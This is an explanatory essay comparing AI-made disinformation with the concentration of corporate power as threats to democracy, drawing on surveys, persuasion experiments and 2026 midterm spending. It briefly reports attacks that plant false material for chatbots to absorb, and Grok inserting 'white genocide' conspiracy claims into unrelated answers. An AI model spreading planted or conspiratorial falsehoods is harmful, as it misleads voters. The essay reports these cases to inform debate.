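# Is AI's main threat to democracy disinformation or the concentration of corporate power?

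## The two positions and what they disagree about

People who worry about what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to democracy fall into two broad camps. One camp fears that fake recordings, fabricated news and automated propaganda will mislead voters. The other fears that the few companies that hold the chips, data and channels everyone else needs will turn this position into political influence. The argument took its present form after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes fluent text on request, and Google, Meta and others then released their own chatbots.

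Most people in each camp accept that disinformation and concentrated corporate power are both problems. They disagree about which should take priority, and the answer affects whether governments focus on measures such as labelling and removing fakes, or on measures such as antitrust law and public investment in AI.

### What the terms mean

Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive, while misinformation is false content regardless of intent. Outsiders can rarely establish intent, so surveys and risk rankings tend to cover misinformation or combine the two. Generative AI, which creates text, images, audio or video on request, can produce either.

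A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. Not every deepfake is disinformation. For example, a campaign video in which a long-dead president endorses a candidate may deceive nobody about who is speaking. Disinformation also doesn't require a deepfake, since a fabricated news article can deceive thousands of people.

Concentration of corporate power means that a few companies control the resources, markets and channels that others depend on, and gain political influence from that control. A company can, however, dominate a market and have little say in politics. In AI, the key resources are data and compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models). *AI and Democracy* (Shevin, Born and Kirby, 2026) drew on interviews with 40 funders, researchers, advocates and technologists, and reported the view that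 six to eight firms dominate access to chips, compute, data and infrastructure.

Much depends on how democracy is defined. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay on AI and elections from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, uses a minimal definition in which power belongs to the people, who choose their rulers in competitive elections. The people Shevin and colleagues interviewed had a broader definition, which included political equality, economic dignity and institutions that answer to the public. The argument that concentrated corporate power is the main threat relies on the last of these, the idea that citizens can check anyone who holds power, elected or not.

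Disinformation directly threatens democracy in the minimal sense, since a fake recording could change who wins an election. A company that owns a country's main AI systems may never interfere with voting. Its money could still decide an election, which would count as a harm even on the minimal definition, but most of the case against concentrated corporate power depends on the broader one. Using the broader definition is legitimate, but it makes harms easier to find, so anyone who argues from it should identify the check on power that stopped working and show that the companies were the reason.

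### Who holds each position

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2024* (2024) ranked misinformation and disinformation first among the dangers of the next two years, based on a September 2023 survey of more than 1,400 risk experts, policymakers and business leaders. The Forum published the ranking in January 2024, early in a cycle of elections open to nearly half the world's population, and linked the result to AI and the coming votes. *Disinformation and societal polarisation among top near-term risks* (Delaney, 2025) reported that the same category came first again a year later. *Don't Panic Yet* cites a large survey of AI researchers in which 86% were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. These figures measure concern, and the Forum's category covers all false content, whether or not AI made it.

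Election-integrity researchers have since adjusted the position. After the 2024 votes, the news site DIGIT quoted Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute in London, who found a lack of evidence that AI had changed any result but warned against complacency. CETaS, the institute's security research centre, later described misuse in the 2025 elections: financial scams, attempts to keep voters at home, fakes that are harder to debunk, and attacks that plant false material where chatbots will absorb it. The position no longer depends on large numbers of fakes. Its strongest version is that the tools keep improving and that, because an election happens on a fixed date, one well-timed fake in a close contest could do its damage before anyone corrects it.

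Meredith Whittaker is probably the best-known critic on the other side. She led a staff walkout at Google, co-founded the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and is president of Signal, a non-profit messaging app. In the AI Now Institute's *What is AI?* she ties the emergence of AI to the surveillance business model, in which companies collect data on people's behaviour and profit by using it to target advertising. On this view, AI extends a power that the advertising companies already had. AI Now's 2023 report focuses on the concentration of corporate power, and the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group in Washington, reaches a similar position from competition law.

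*AI, Inequality and Democratic Backsliding*, an essay from Tech Policy Press, argues that many people focus on the manipulation of information, while the more fundamental concern is ownership and the control that comes with it. One reason, according to *Democracy Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, is that worries about deepfakes and bots concern manipulation inside a political system whose balance of power stays roughly the same. If AI shifts that balance, focusing on them misses the larger change. The two threats therefore differ in kind, but this doesn't establish how large either one is. Manipulation within a stable system can still put the wrong government in office, and a shift in the balance of power may turn out to be slow or slight.

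### Whittaker and François

Al Jazeera English's *AI and Surveillance Capitalism* (2024) presented both positions in a conversation between Whittaker and Camille François, a disinformation researcher who was helping to lead a French presidential initiative on AI and democracy. The two had once shared an office at Google, and they agree on a good deal, which makes their remaining disagreement easier to see.

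Part of the disagreement is about who has the technology. Around 2019, François experimented with GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator, and imagined "read fakes", a textual counterpart to deepfakes, creeping over the internet like grey goo. At the time this was a question for specialists, but she said it became urgent once "everybody has access to these technologies". Whittaker drew the opposite lesson from ChatGPT. It cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a day to run, and only a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, had the data and servers for such systems, so she called them "not technologies of the many". Both observations can be true, because a chatbot is cheap to use, which worries François, and expensive to build, which worries Whittaker.

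They also differed on what to do first. When an audience member asked how anything could change while private interests ran the systems, Whittaker called it a question about capitalism rather than technology. She had already blamed incentives, arguing that companies that must report growth every quarter will put profit ahead of the concerns their own researchers raise. François said she struggled with the same question, but that people in her field have to attend to "the fires that are in the building". One of her examples was "that your election is at risk". She wanted shared, open-source tools for people doing this work, so they would also have room to invent alternatives.

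In the second half, they discussed disinformation. François described field work from around 2015 with journalists and human rights activists, including the programme's host, Maria Ressa, when governments were hacking such people's phones. These targets were also the first to notice something wrong on social media. François treated networks of fake accounts as a security problem, using forensic analysis and naming the culprit where possible. She said Silicon Valley paid attention only after Russia used troll farms, organised teams that run fake accounts, against the 2016 US presidential election. That led people to expect technology companies to take responsibility for protecting democracies.

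Whittaker called these problems "very real, very pernicious" but objected to the remedies. She cited the UK's Online Safety Act, which she said takes the giant platforms as given, extends surveillance and control to governments, and leaves the surveillance business model in place. She feared giving such powers to American states that ban books or prosecute women over reproductive health care. François answered "Absolutely" and called for platforms that do not depend on the surveillance business model. Asked whether the solution was to break up the big companies, Whittaker said she had no single fix and that the political will for bold regulation was missing.

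So they agree more about the cause than about the remedy. If advertising incentives drive the spread of falsehood, a law that leaves them in place doesn't address the cause. But if the vote is three weeks away, reform of the advertising market will come too late. Neither speaker offered the evidence needed to decide between their positions. Whittaker did not show that platforms with another business model carry less disinformation, and François did not show that better-equipped safety teams had protected an election.

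### Disinformation researchers after 2024

Some disinformation specialists have since shifted their attention to other risks from AI. Samuel Woolley holds a chair in disinformation studies at the University of Pittsburgh, and Dean Jackson is a fellow at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. In *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, Jackson and Woolley (2025) conclude that AI made deceptive content easier to produce in 2024, but that more of it makes little difference on a saturated internet, and that persuading people of what they already believe takes no technical sophistication. They therefore turn to longer-term risks.

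They expect officials and candidates to use AI to simplify or replace their contact with the public, which would break the feedback between rulers and ruled. Their example is from 2017, before generative AI, when the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. It received 22 million comments. Roughly a third came from automated accounts that telecommunications companies had created, and another third came from one computer science student. The episode fits both positions, since it involved false identities on a large scale and companies that used them to influence a regulator.

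The next risk is the concentration of wealth and power. Jackson and Woolley argue that wealthy elites tolerate democracy's demands for redistribution partly because they need an educated workforce, and that workers' bargaining power sustains this arrangement. Owners who believe that AI can replace those workers lose a reason to accept the demands. Elections might continue as a façade. Jackson and Woolley cite research in which inequality predicts democratic decline, even in old democracies. However, that research is about inequality in general, and the claim that AI will increase inequality is still a forecast. Jackson and Woolley themselves put the long-term risks years or decades away.

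The last risk combines the two fears, because a chatbot that spreads falsehoods or withholds information is a product that one company controls. As chatbots answer questions directly, news sites lose visitors and income, and a few companies gain control over what the public reads. Social media mostly pass on what people have written, whereas a chatbot composes its own answers within limits its maker sets. Jackson and Woolley give two warnings of where this could lead: Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, answered unrelated questions with conspiracy theories about "white genocide" in South Africa, and the Chinese model DeepSeek refused to answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

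Not everyone who is sceptical about the effect of AI disinformation on the 2024 elections concludes that concentrated corporate power is the main threat. *Don't Panic Yet* reaches a similar verdict on those elections but lists voter disenfranchisement, intimidation of election officials, attacks on journalists and state oppression as more pressing threats. Whichever of AI's two threats is larger, it could still rank below these.

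### How widely people hold each fear

The best international figures on fakes come from the Reuters Institute's *What do people want?*, for which Ipsos surveyed about 2,000 people online in each of eight countries in October 2024. On average, 84% were concerned about the use of generative AI to create fake content, 87% about misinformation online, and 80% about how big technology companies use personal data. The four-point gap between AI fakes and data use is the nearest thing to a direct comparison. It is a rough one, because data use is only one part of corporate power and more than two thirds of respondents were concerned about each item on the list.

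American pollsters have since asked about power more directly. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that in June 2026, 52% of registered voters considered Big Tech a greater threat to the country's future than big government, while 47% chose government. In 2019 the figures were 35% and 58%. The five-point lead is small given a margin of error of three points on each figure, but the reversal is large. In a July 2025 survey of 1,000 voters by the Napolitan News Service (2025), 59% thought that AI gives more power to the companies that create it than to the people who use it. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports an October 2025 poll of 2,980 Americans, in which 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. On the development of data centres, 71% did not trust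 big technology companies at all to act in society's interest, and 59% said the same of the national government.

Other polls have sponsors with a stake in the answer. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reports a YouGov survey, commissioned by a new lobby for smaller technology firms called the Little Tech Association, in which 71% agreed that large tech companies have too much power. The Tech Oversight Project's *Majority of Americans Question Trump's Cozy Relationship with Big Tech* (2026) reports a Morning Consult survey of 1,800 voters, in which 61% said that tech companies have too much influence in Washington and 19% said they do not.

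The percentages are lower when people have to choose among industries. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) includes an April poll that let respondents pick up to three industries they thought had too much influence over US politics. Of those respondents, 34% picked tech and AI companies, fewer than the 40% who picked oil and gas.

Large majorities hold both fears, and none of these pollsters asked people to choose between them. Even if they had, the answers would not settle which threat is greater. *Don't Panic Yet* suggests that the fear of AI-made misinformation may be so common partly because people tend to think others are easier to fool than they are. People can also distrust technology companies for reasons that have little to do with democracy, such as a data centre planned nearby.

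### Three tests for a "main" threat

Calling one threat the main one requires a standard that applies equally to both, and the obvious one to start with is observed harm. Each threat would cause harm through a series of steps. With disinformation, someone makes a fake, it reaches voters, they believe it, and they vote differently, stay home or stop trusting the count. With concentration, a few companies control what AI requires, gain money and leverage from that control, and use them to shape laws or public debate, until citizens lose the means to check the companies. Evidence for an early step, such as a count of deepfakes or a company's market share, does not establish that the later steps followed.

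Reversibility matters because a lasting harm can be worse than a larger but temporary one. Fact-checkers can correct a false story, and voters can remove a government at the next election, unless it has changed the rules while in office. Courts and legislatures can break up or regulate a dominant company, but that remedy weakens if the company has gained influence over the people who would have to apply it, and becomes expensive once hospitals, schools and ministries depend on the company's systems.

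The remaining test is whether removing one threat would shrink the other. If every deepfake vanished, the same companies would still own the data centres and employ the lobbyists. Ending the largest companies' dominance would reduce the spread of falsehood if Whittaker is right about incentives, because platforms would no longer make their money from attention and personal data. But propagandists could still make fakes with open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public and which anyone can download and run.

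## How AI-made falsehoods could change an election, and what has been measured

Producing a fake is the first step in using one to change an election, and AI has made that step much cheaper. Worried and sceptical researchers disagree mainly about whether cheaper production affects the later steps, from reaching voters to changing their votes.

Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, voters received automated phone calls in which an AI clone of President Joe Biden's voice asked them not to vote. AI made the recording easy to produce, but Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that a voice impersonator could have made it about as easily. Automated dialling, which delivered it, is a much older technology. To keep voters at home, the call had to convince them that the president was phoning them personally, but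 it did not have to change their opinion of him, as most political fakes must. It is unclear how many people believed the call. The Federal Communications Commission later fined the perpetrator $6 million.

### Making a fake

Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39. Candidates and their supporters had used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they apparently just wanted better material. One Californian candidate with laryngitis typed his remarks and had a clone of his own voice read them out. For the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that making the same content with hired actors, video editors or Photoshop experts would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars each.

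Many successful fakes are cruder than that. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project, an American non-profit, collected nearly 1,000 false claims about the 2024 US election and found that generative AI was involved in 6% of them. Cheap fakes, which are media doctored or taken out of context without AI, appeared seven times as often as AI content. In Bangladesh, they were over 20 times as common as deepfakes. The Alan Turing Institute counted 27 AI-made items that went viral across the UK, French and EU elections that year.

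These counts include only fakes that somebody noticed, and the cost estimates cover one item at a time. A campaign that wants a single video can easily afford a few hundred dollars, but the cost adds up for someone who wants ten thousand different ones, and AI changes that total considerably. The value of so many fakes still depends on whether anyone sees them.

### Reaching voters

In *Don't Panic Yet*, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay call getting people to see a message the main bottleneck. People have limited time, and during a campaign every new item competes with other political messages and with entertainment. AI makes messages cheaper to produce but not to deliver. Most people rely on a few sources they trust for political news, and those sources risk their reputations if a competitor catches them using AI to mislead. The people who see a lot of false content are a small, motivated group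 who mostly go looking for it. Someone who wants to read that the other party is corrupt already has plenty to choose from, so a thousand more stories will mostly compete for the same reader.

The argument's proponents acknowledge that it has limits. Simon and Altay accept that a fake could have more influence where little other information circulates, as might be the case in an obscure local race. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar argument about demand, and say it may apply best to polarised countries where the main parties are equally able to reach voters. It also applies less well to phone calls and private messages, which reach people without going through a news feed.

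### Changing beliefs and votes

People who see a fake may not believe it. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people were good on average at spotting false news and more often made the mistake of doubting true news. Realistic images give a faker limited help because people also judge a video by who shared it, so a poor phone clip from the BBC will have more influence than a polished one from a stranger.

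Fact-checks reliably correct misperceptions, but they hardly affect how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote. This suggests that convincing people of a falsehood may often have little effect on their votes too.

The best evidence on votes comes from field experiments, in which researchers randomly choose whom a campaign contacts and compare them with the rest. Simon and Altay cite Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who pooled 40 such experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections. The average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero, as it was in nine experiments of their own. Another team showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. When researchers removed political ads from users' Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election,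 they detected no change in turnout or views of the candidates.

These results are the strongest reason to doubt that fakes decide elections, but they concern ordinary campaigning. The average effect could be zero even if a few messages worked and a few backfired, and researchers could hardly test a fabricated scandal by releasing it to half an electorate. Kalla and Broockman's figure is also for general elections, in which many people vote for their party, whereas the Biden robocall came during a primary, where party loyalty cannot settle the choice.

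### The AI-made ads of 2026

Much of the evidence from 2024 concerns fakes that circulated on social media. In 2026, American campaigns put AI-made material into paid advertising, which let them pay to reach voters. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reported at least 164 such ads by 4 September, backed by just under $80 million, up from 33 ads and about $20 million in May. By mid-October the project had found more than 220, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). Spending had by then reached $137 million, according to Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), which drew on the New York Times. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026), a short summary of a Poynter report, put the final figure at $187 million.

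The $187 million was more than 3,000 times the comparable spending in the 2024 cycle, which implies that only about $60,000 was spent then. The 2024 elections therefore offer almost no evidence about AI in paid advertising. But $187 million is little more than 1% of the $15 billion spent on the whole 2024 cycle.

Wesleyan's researchers found the ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for AI visuals in their own tracking, so they call their totals an undercount. In their September list, Republican candidates and pro-Republican groups sponsored 80% of the ads, and 69% of the ads carried no AI disclaimer. No federal rule requires a disclaimer, and state laws vary, as two of the project's directors explain (Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*).

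AI-made ads are not necessarily deceptive, whether or not they carry a disclaimer. Brumfiel's *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan list includes ads that AI only enhanced, and that many candidates used AI to improve their own image as well as to attack opponents. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) describes cartoonish ads for Los Angeles mayoral candidate Spencer Pratt that worked more like memes than deepfakes.

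PolitiFact describes one of the ads against James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. The ad, from a group called Citizens for Sanity, shows a lifelike Talarico appearing to proclaim that Jesus was a radical feminist while a woman hurries three children past him, a scene that never happened. Many other ads are harder to classify. Republican sponsors often used AI to show an opponent beside Hillary Clinton or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which could be read as inventing a meeting or only as illustrating that both are Democrats.

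Opinion on whether the ads worked shifted with the result. Before the vote, The Express Tribune (2026) reported that strategists and experts thought they appeared effective. After Talarico won and Republicans suffered heavy losses, NPR published a report titled *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), in which Republican strategists said that campaigns were still learning how to use AI.

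The Republicans' defeat in Texas does not show what effect the ads had, because the party might have lost by more or by less without them. To find out, someone would have to run the ads in some randomly chosen areas, keep them out of others and compare the votes.

Prabowo Subianto's victory in Indonesia's 2024 presidential election is weak evidence that AI works, just as Talarico's is weak evidence that it fails. During the 2024 campaign, the Golkar party posted a video in which an AI-made Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates. NPR (2024) reported that Prabowo, Suharto's son-in-law, had Golkar's support and won the presidency. AI-generated cartoons had also softened the image of Prabowo, a former general accused of human rights abuses.

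Surveys about the ads don't show whether they persuade people either. Greenwood (2026) reported in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* that consumers tended to prefer human-made ads, but an ad can influence people who dislike it. Simon and Altay warn that ratings are a poor guide to persuasion, partly because people rate messages higher when they already agree with them.

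### Chatbots that argue

Experiments with chatbots measure persuasion directly by randomly assigning people to conversations and recording how their views change. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues. They instructed each model to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their answers with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

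The average version of the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points in conversations of about nine minutes. One combining the most persuasive features would move it by an estimated 15.9 points. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a written 200-word message. A month later, between 36% and 42% of its effect remained.

Written messages from AI can also change attitudes. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, showed this in three experiments with 4,829 people, on subjects as divisive as a ban on assault weapons. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interacting with readers nor tailoring messages to them was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. This conflicts with the British findings on conversation but largely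 matches those on tailoring, which added less than half a point. The results on tailoring weaken the common fear that AI will find the right argument for each voter. However, the British researchers gave the models only a few personal details, far fewer than a large technology company could supply.

The most effective instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which raised the effect from 8.3 points under a basic instruction to 10.6. It also made the most persuasive models less accurate. Under this instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under others. For the most persuasive combinations of model and method, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The falsehoods look like a by-product of making more claims, so a campaign could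 spread many of them through a chatbot without choosing any particular lie.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared newer models with human persuaders. Some of these people competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The effects below are rises in agreement compared with people who had a neutral chat.

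| Persuader | Number of people | Effect (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI, averaged over the two studies with online workers and debaters | – | 13.9 |

AI's advantage came from how much it could write. It replied with about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the two were about equally persuasive.

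Most of the effect wore off. When the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect.

The researchers in these experiments paid their participants and mostly measured agreement with policies, whereas voters in an election choose between candidates and hear from both sides. The 2026 conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would spend that long arguing with a chatbot unpaid. A party's own chatbot would also look partisan, and in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of economic misconceptions when they thought it was biased.

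The results still have some relevance outside the laboratory. Participants in the 2025 experiments could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. In the 2026 experiments, which also measured behaviour, AI persuaded people to give about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional canvassers did. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier research in which AI shifted voters' preferences.

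The effect on an election depends heavily on how many voters a campaign reaches. As a rough estimate, if a campaign got one voter in a hundred to have such a conversation, and each moved by 12.9 points, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.13 points that day and about 0.02 points some months later. These points measure agreement with a policy, so the effect on votes could be smaller. A campaign that could reach people through the chatbots they already use might have a far larger effect, but it would need the cooperation of the companies that own them.

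Chatbots can also mislead voters when nobody is trying to persuade them. Kapoor and Narayanan note that chatbots often answer questions about elections incorrectly, and Simon and Altay add that chatbots sound equally certain whether they are right or wrong. Simon and Altay expect limited harm, since friends and relatives also get things wrong and people cope. They also cite a 2024 survey in which only 7% of people used generative AI for political news, though that figure will become less reassuring as more people use it this way.

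### Close races, hidden fakes and the liar's dividend

A well-timed fake could decide a close election even if its effect were small and soon faded. This is the strongest reply to evidence about average effects, and it is a sound argument that AI could change a result. But a leaflet or a rainstorm could also decide a close election, so the argument doesn't show that AI is a bigger threat than the many other things that can do the same.

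Another reply is that the databases contain only the fakes that people caught. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that theirs may have many gaps, although a similar German Marshall Fund list covering a longer period has only 133 entries. Journalists and fact-checkers are unlikely to all miss a fake that millions of people see publicly, but they could miss a chatbot that argues with voters one at a time or a fake that spreads through private messages. Campaigns and covert influence operations now reportedly use AI for one-on-one conversations with voters, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. The low counts are therefore good evidence about public posts but much weaker evidence about private messages and conversations.

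The remaining reply is that a politician caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as AI-made, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Counts of deepfakes don't include this harm, because the recording is genuine. Simon and Altay consider the risk real and cite limited evidence that the tactic can work for politicians, but they doubt that AI adds much to ordinary lying. Partisans will accept a convenient denial anyway, and investigators can often check a recording against other footage and witnesses.

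They may be underrating it. In the meta-analysis they cite, people were already too sceptical of true news, and a false cry of "deepfake" exploits that tendency. In a small German experiment, people who had watched a deepfake trusted all types of media less, even after learning that it was fake. But they saw only one short video, and the researchers did not check whether the distrust lasted.

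## How control of AI by a few companies could weaken democracy

The companies that run search engines, feeds and chatbots already have an audience, while someone who makes a fake still has to get it in front of voters. Critics of these companies' power also argue that when they control a market, other firms, news organisations and governments come to depend on them, which gives them political influence. The evidence is strong for market control and dependence, weaker for political influence, and weakest for the loss of public control.

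### From advertising to AI

Meredith Whittaker traced the history behind this view in her May 2024 speech in Hamburg accepting the Helmut Schmidt Future Prize. In the 1990s, she said, the Clinton administration opened the internet to business, put no limits on the data companies could collect about people, and endorsed advertising as the way to pay for it. Advertisers want to know who is likely to buy, so companies had a reason to record as much behaviour as they could. Early internet companies built up enormous stores of data and the machines to process them. Then, in 2012, researchers showed that AI techniques from the 1980s recognised images far better when they had enough data and computing power. Whittaker concludes that AI's success since then comes from the surveillance business model rather than from new science, and that it favoured the companies that already had the data and computing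 power.

This history fits Google and Meta well, but it fits Nvidia and Microsoft less well, since they grew rich on chips and software. It also doesn't explain how OpenAI and Anthropic built leading models without an advertising platform of their own. In *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, an Open Markets Institute report, Von Thun and Hanley (2024) acknowledge that much of the core training material is publicly available. They argue that private data still helps companies refine their models, and that a popular chatbot collects conversations that can be used to improve it, which attracts more users. But compute and capital probably explain more of today's concentration than surveillance data does.

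By their figures, a few companies supplied most of the cloud computing and advanced chips in 2024. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two thirds of the market for cloud computing, the renting out of computing power over the internet. Nvidia designed, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured, an estimated 80% to 95% of the most advanced chips. Microsoft had also invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon had invested $6 billion in Anthropic.

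The Open Markets Institute adds to Whittaker's account mainly by explaining how a company extends its control from one market to the next. A cloud provider can offer a startup computing power in return for privileged access to the startup's technology, or bundle its own AI with software that customers already use. Von Thun and Hanley note that most of these practices target competitors rather than the public, so any harm to citizens is indirect. They also wrote that the largest companies had not yet fully entrenched their power over AI.

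*Confronting Tech Power*, a 2023 report by the AI Now Institute, describes how AI companies benefit from international rivalry as well as from their market shares. American politicians increasingly treat these companies as national assets in a race with China, which makes restraining them look like weakening the country.

### Who depends on the large companies

AI Now called AI startups "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech", because they rent their servers from the large companies and often hope to be bought by one. To show how a large company can use this position, AI Now cited Microsoft's threat in early 2023 to restrict customers' access to Bing search data if they used that data to develop rivals to GPT-4.

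The sums have since become much larger. In November 2026, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the quarter's rate of $17 billion. Few newcomers could commit to spending that much. But a supplier that expects tens of billions of dollars from a customer as large as Anthropic also depends on that customer. *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, a chapter of AI Now's own 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, describes the two sides as increasingly dependent on each other.

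*Artificial Power* also claimed that AI had no profitable uses and that none were on the horizon, but the same accounts show that Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, before a loss of $567 million in the third. The profit weakens the AI Now Institute's argument that the industry is a bubble. It may strengthen the argument about power, because a company with paying customers can keep its position longer than one that depends on investors.

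Open-weight models are the best evidence against the view that a few companies tightly control AI. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. If anyone can download a model nearly as good as the leaders', no single company can decide who uses AI or what it may say.

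David Gray Widder, Whittaker and Sarah Myers West answered this argument in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024). They accept that open models let people inspect and adapt a system. But building one from scratch takes data, labour and compute on a scale that few can afford, and running one for millions of users takes large numbers of chips, often in the big companies' data centres. Developers also rely on software tools that Meta and Google created. AI Now makes a similar point about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap model alarmed investors in January 2025, arguing that if cheaper models lead people to use more AI, the cloud companies earn more from running it.

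AI Now also argues that the cloud companies benefit whether compute is scarce or plentiful, which makes the claim hard to disprove. It is more useful to distinguish the model from the machines it runs on. A newspaper or ministry that runs an open model can change computing suppliers without losing the model, and no company can change the model's answers overnight. It still has to pay someone for computing power. This option also depends on developers continuing to release their models, and Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* points out that the big internet platforms championed openness while they were growing and restricted it once they were dominant.

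Governments and news organisations depend on the same companies. According to AI Now, many national governments turned to them for basic functions during the pandemic. In 2017 a fault in one Amazon storage service disrupted several hospital systems. The Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest* (2023) argues that monopoly in AI will worsen the decline of journalism and the spread of misinformation. A news site that relies on Google for its readers has little bargaining power when Google's AI answers draw those readers away.

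All this establishes dependence, but a ministry can depend on a company without taking orders from it.

### Who chooses what AI is for

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson offer one account of how economic control becomes political. They argue that technology has no fixed direction. The people with the most power and the most persuasive vision choose what it is used for, and they tend to choose what suits them. Whether everyone else gains depends on whether the technology makes workers more valuable or merely replaces them, and on whether workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share.

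Acemoglu and Johnson's best-known example is the British Industrial Revolution. Textile machinery made factory owners rich, but for decades workers' real wages hardly rose and their hours grew longer. Wages improved later, after new technologies created new kinds of work and after unions and political reform gave workers more influence. Acemoglu and Johnson fear that today's companies are steering AI towards automation and surveillance, which would leave workers poorer and less able to challenge the companies' later decisions.

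The same history also supports a more hopeful view, because Britain gave the vote to many more men during the nineteenth century even as industrial fortunes grew. Concentrated wealth did not prevent democracy from expanding. Acemoglu and Johnson would reply that people had to organise and fight for those reforms. Their argument therefore implies that the power of AI companies endangers democracy, but that people could limit it by organising.

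### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Leading the Future, a network of American super PACs launched in August 2025, supports light regulation of AI and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors.

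The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. The company gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that none of the money went to elections.

Published spending totals differ because they count different things. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives $250 million for the super PACs of the AI and cryptocurrency industries together. Crypto accounts for $170 million of that, leaving about $80 million for AI, which matches the $79 million that Stan reports for AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. Sledge's figure of $50.7 million covers only what the two main networks spent in the primaries. The roughly $100 million sometimes given for Leading the Future is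 the amount it launched with, and the "hundreds of millions" in In These Times' *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms* includes donations by technology companies and their executives more generally. The $187 million that campaigns of all kinds spent on AI-made ads is a separate figure.

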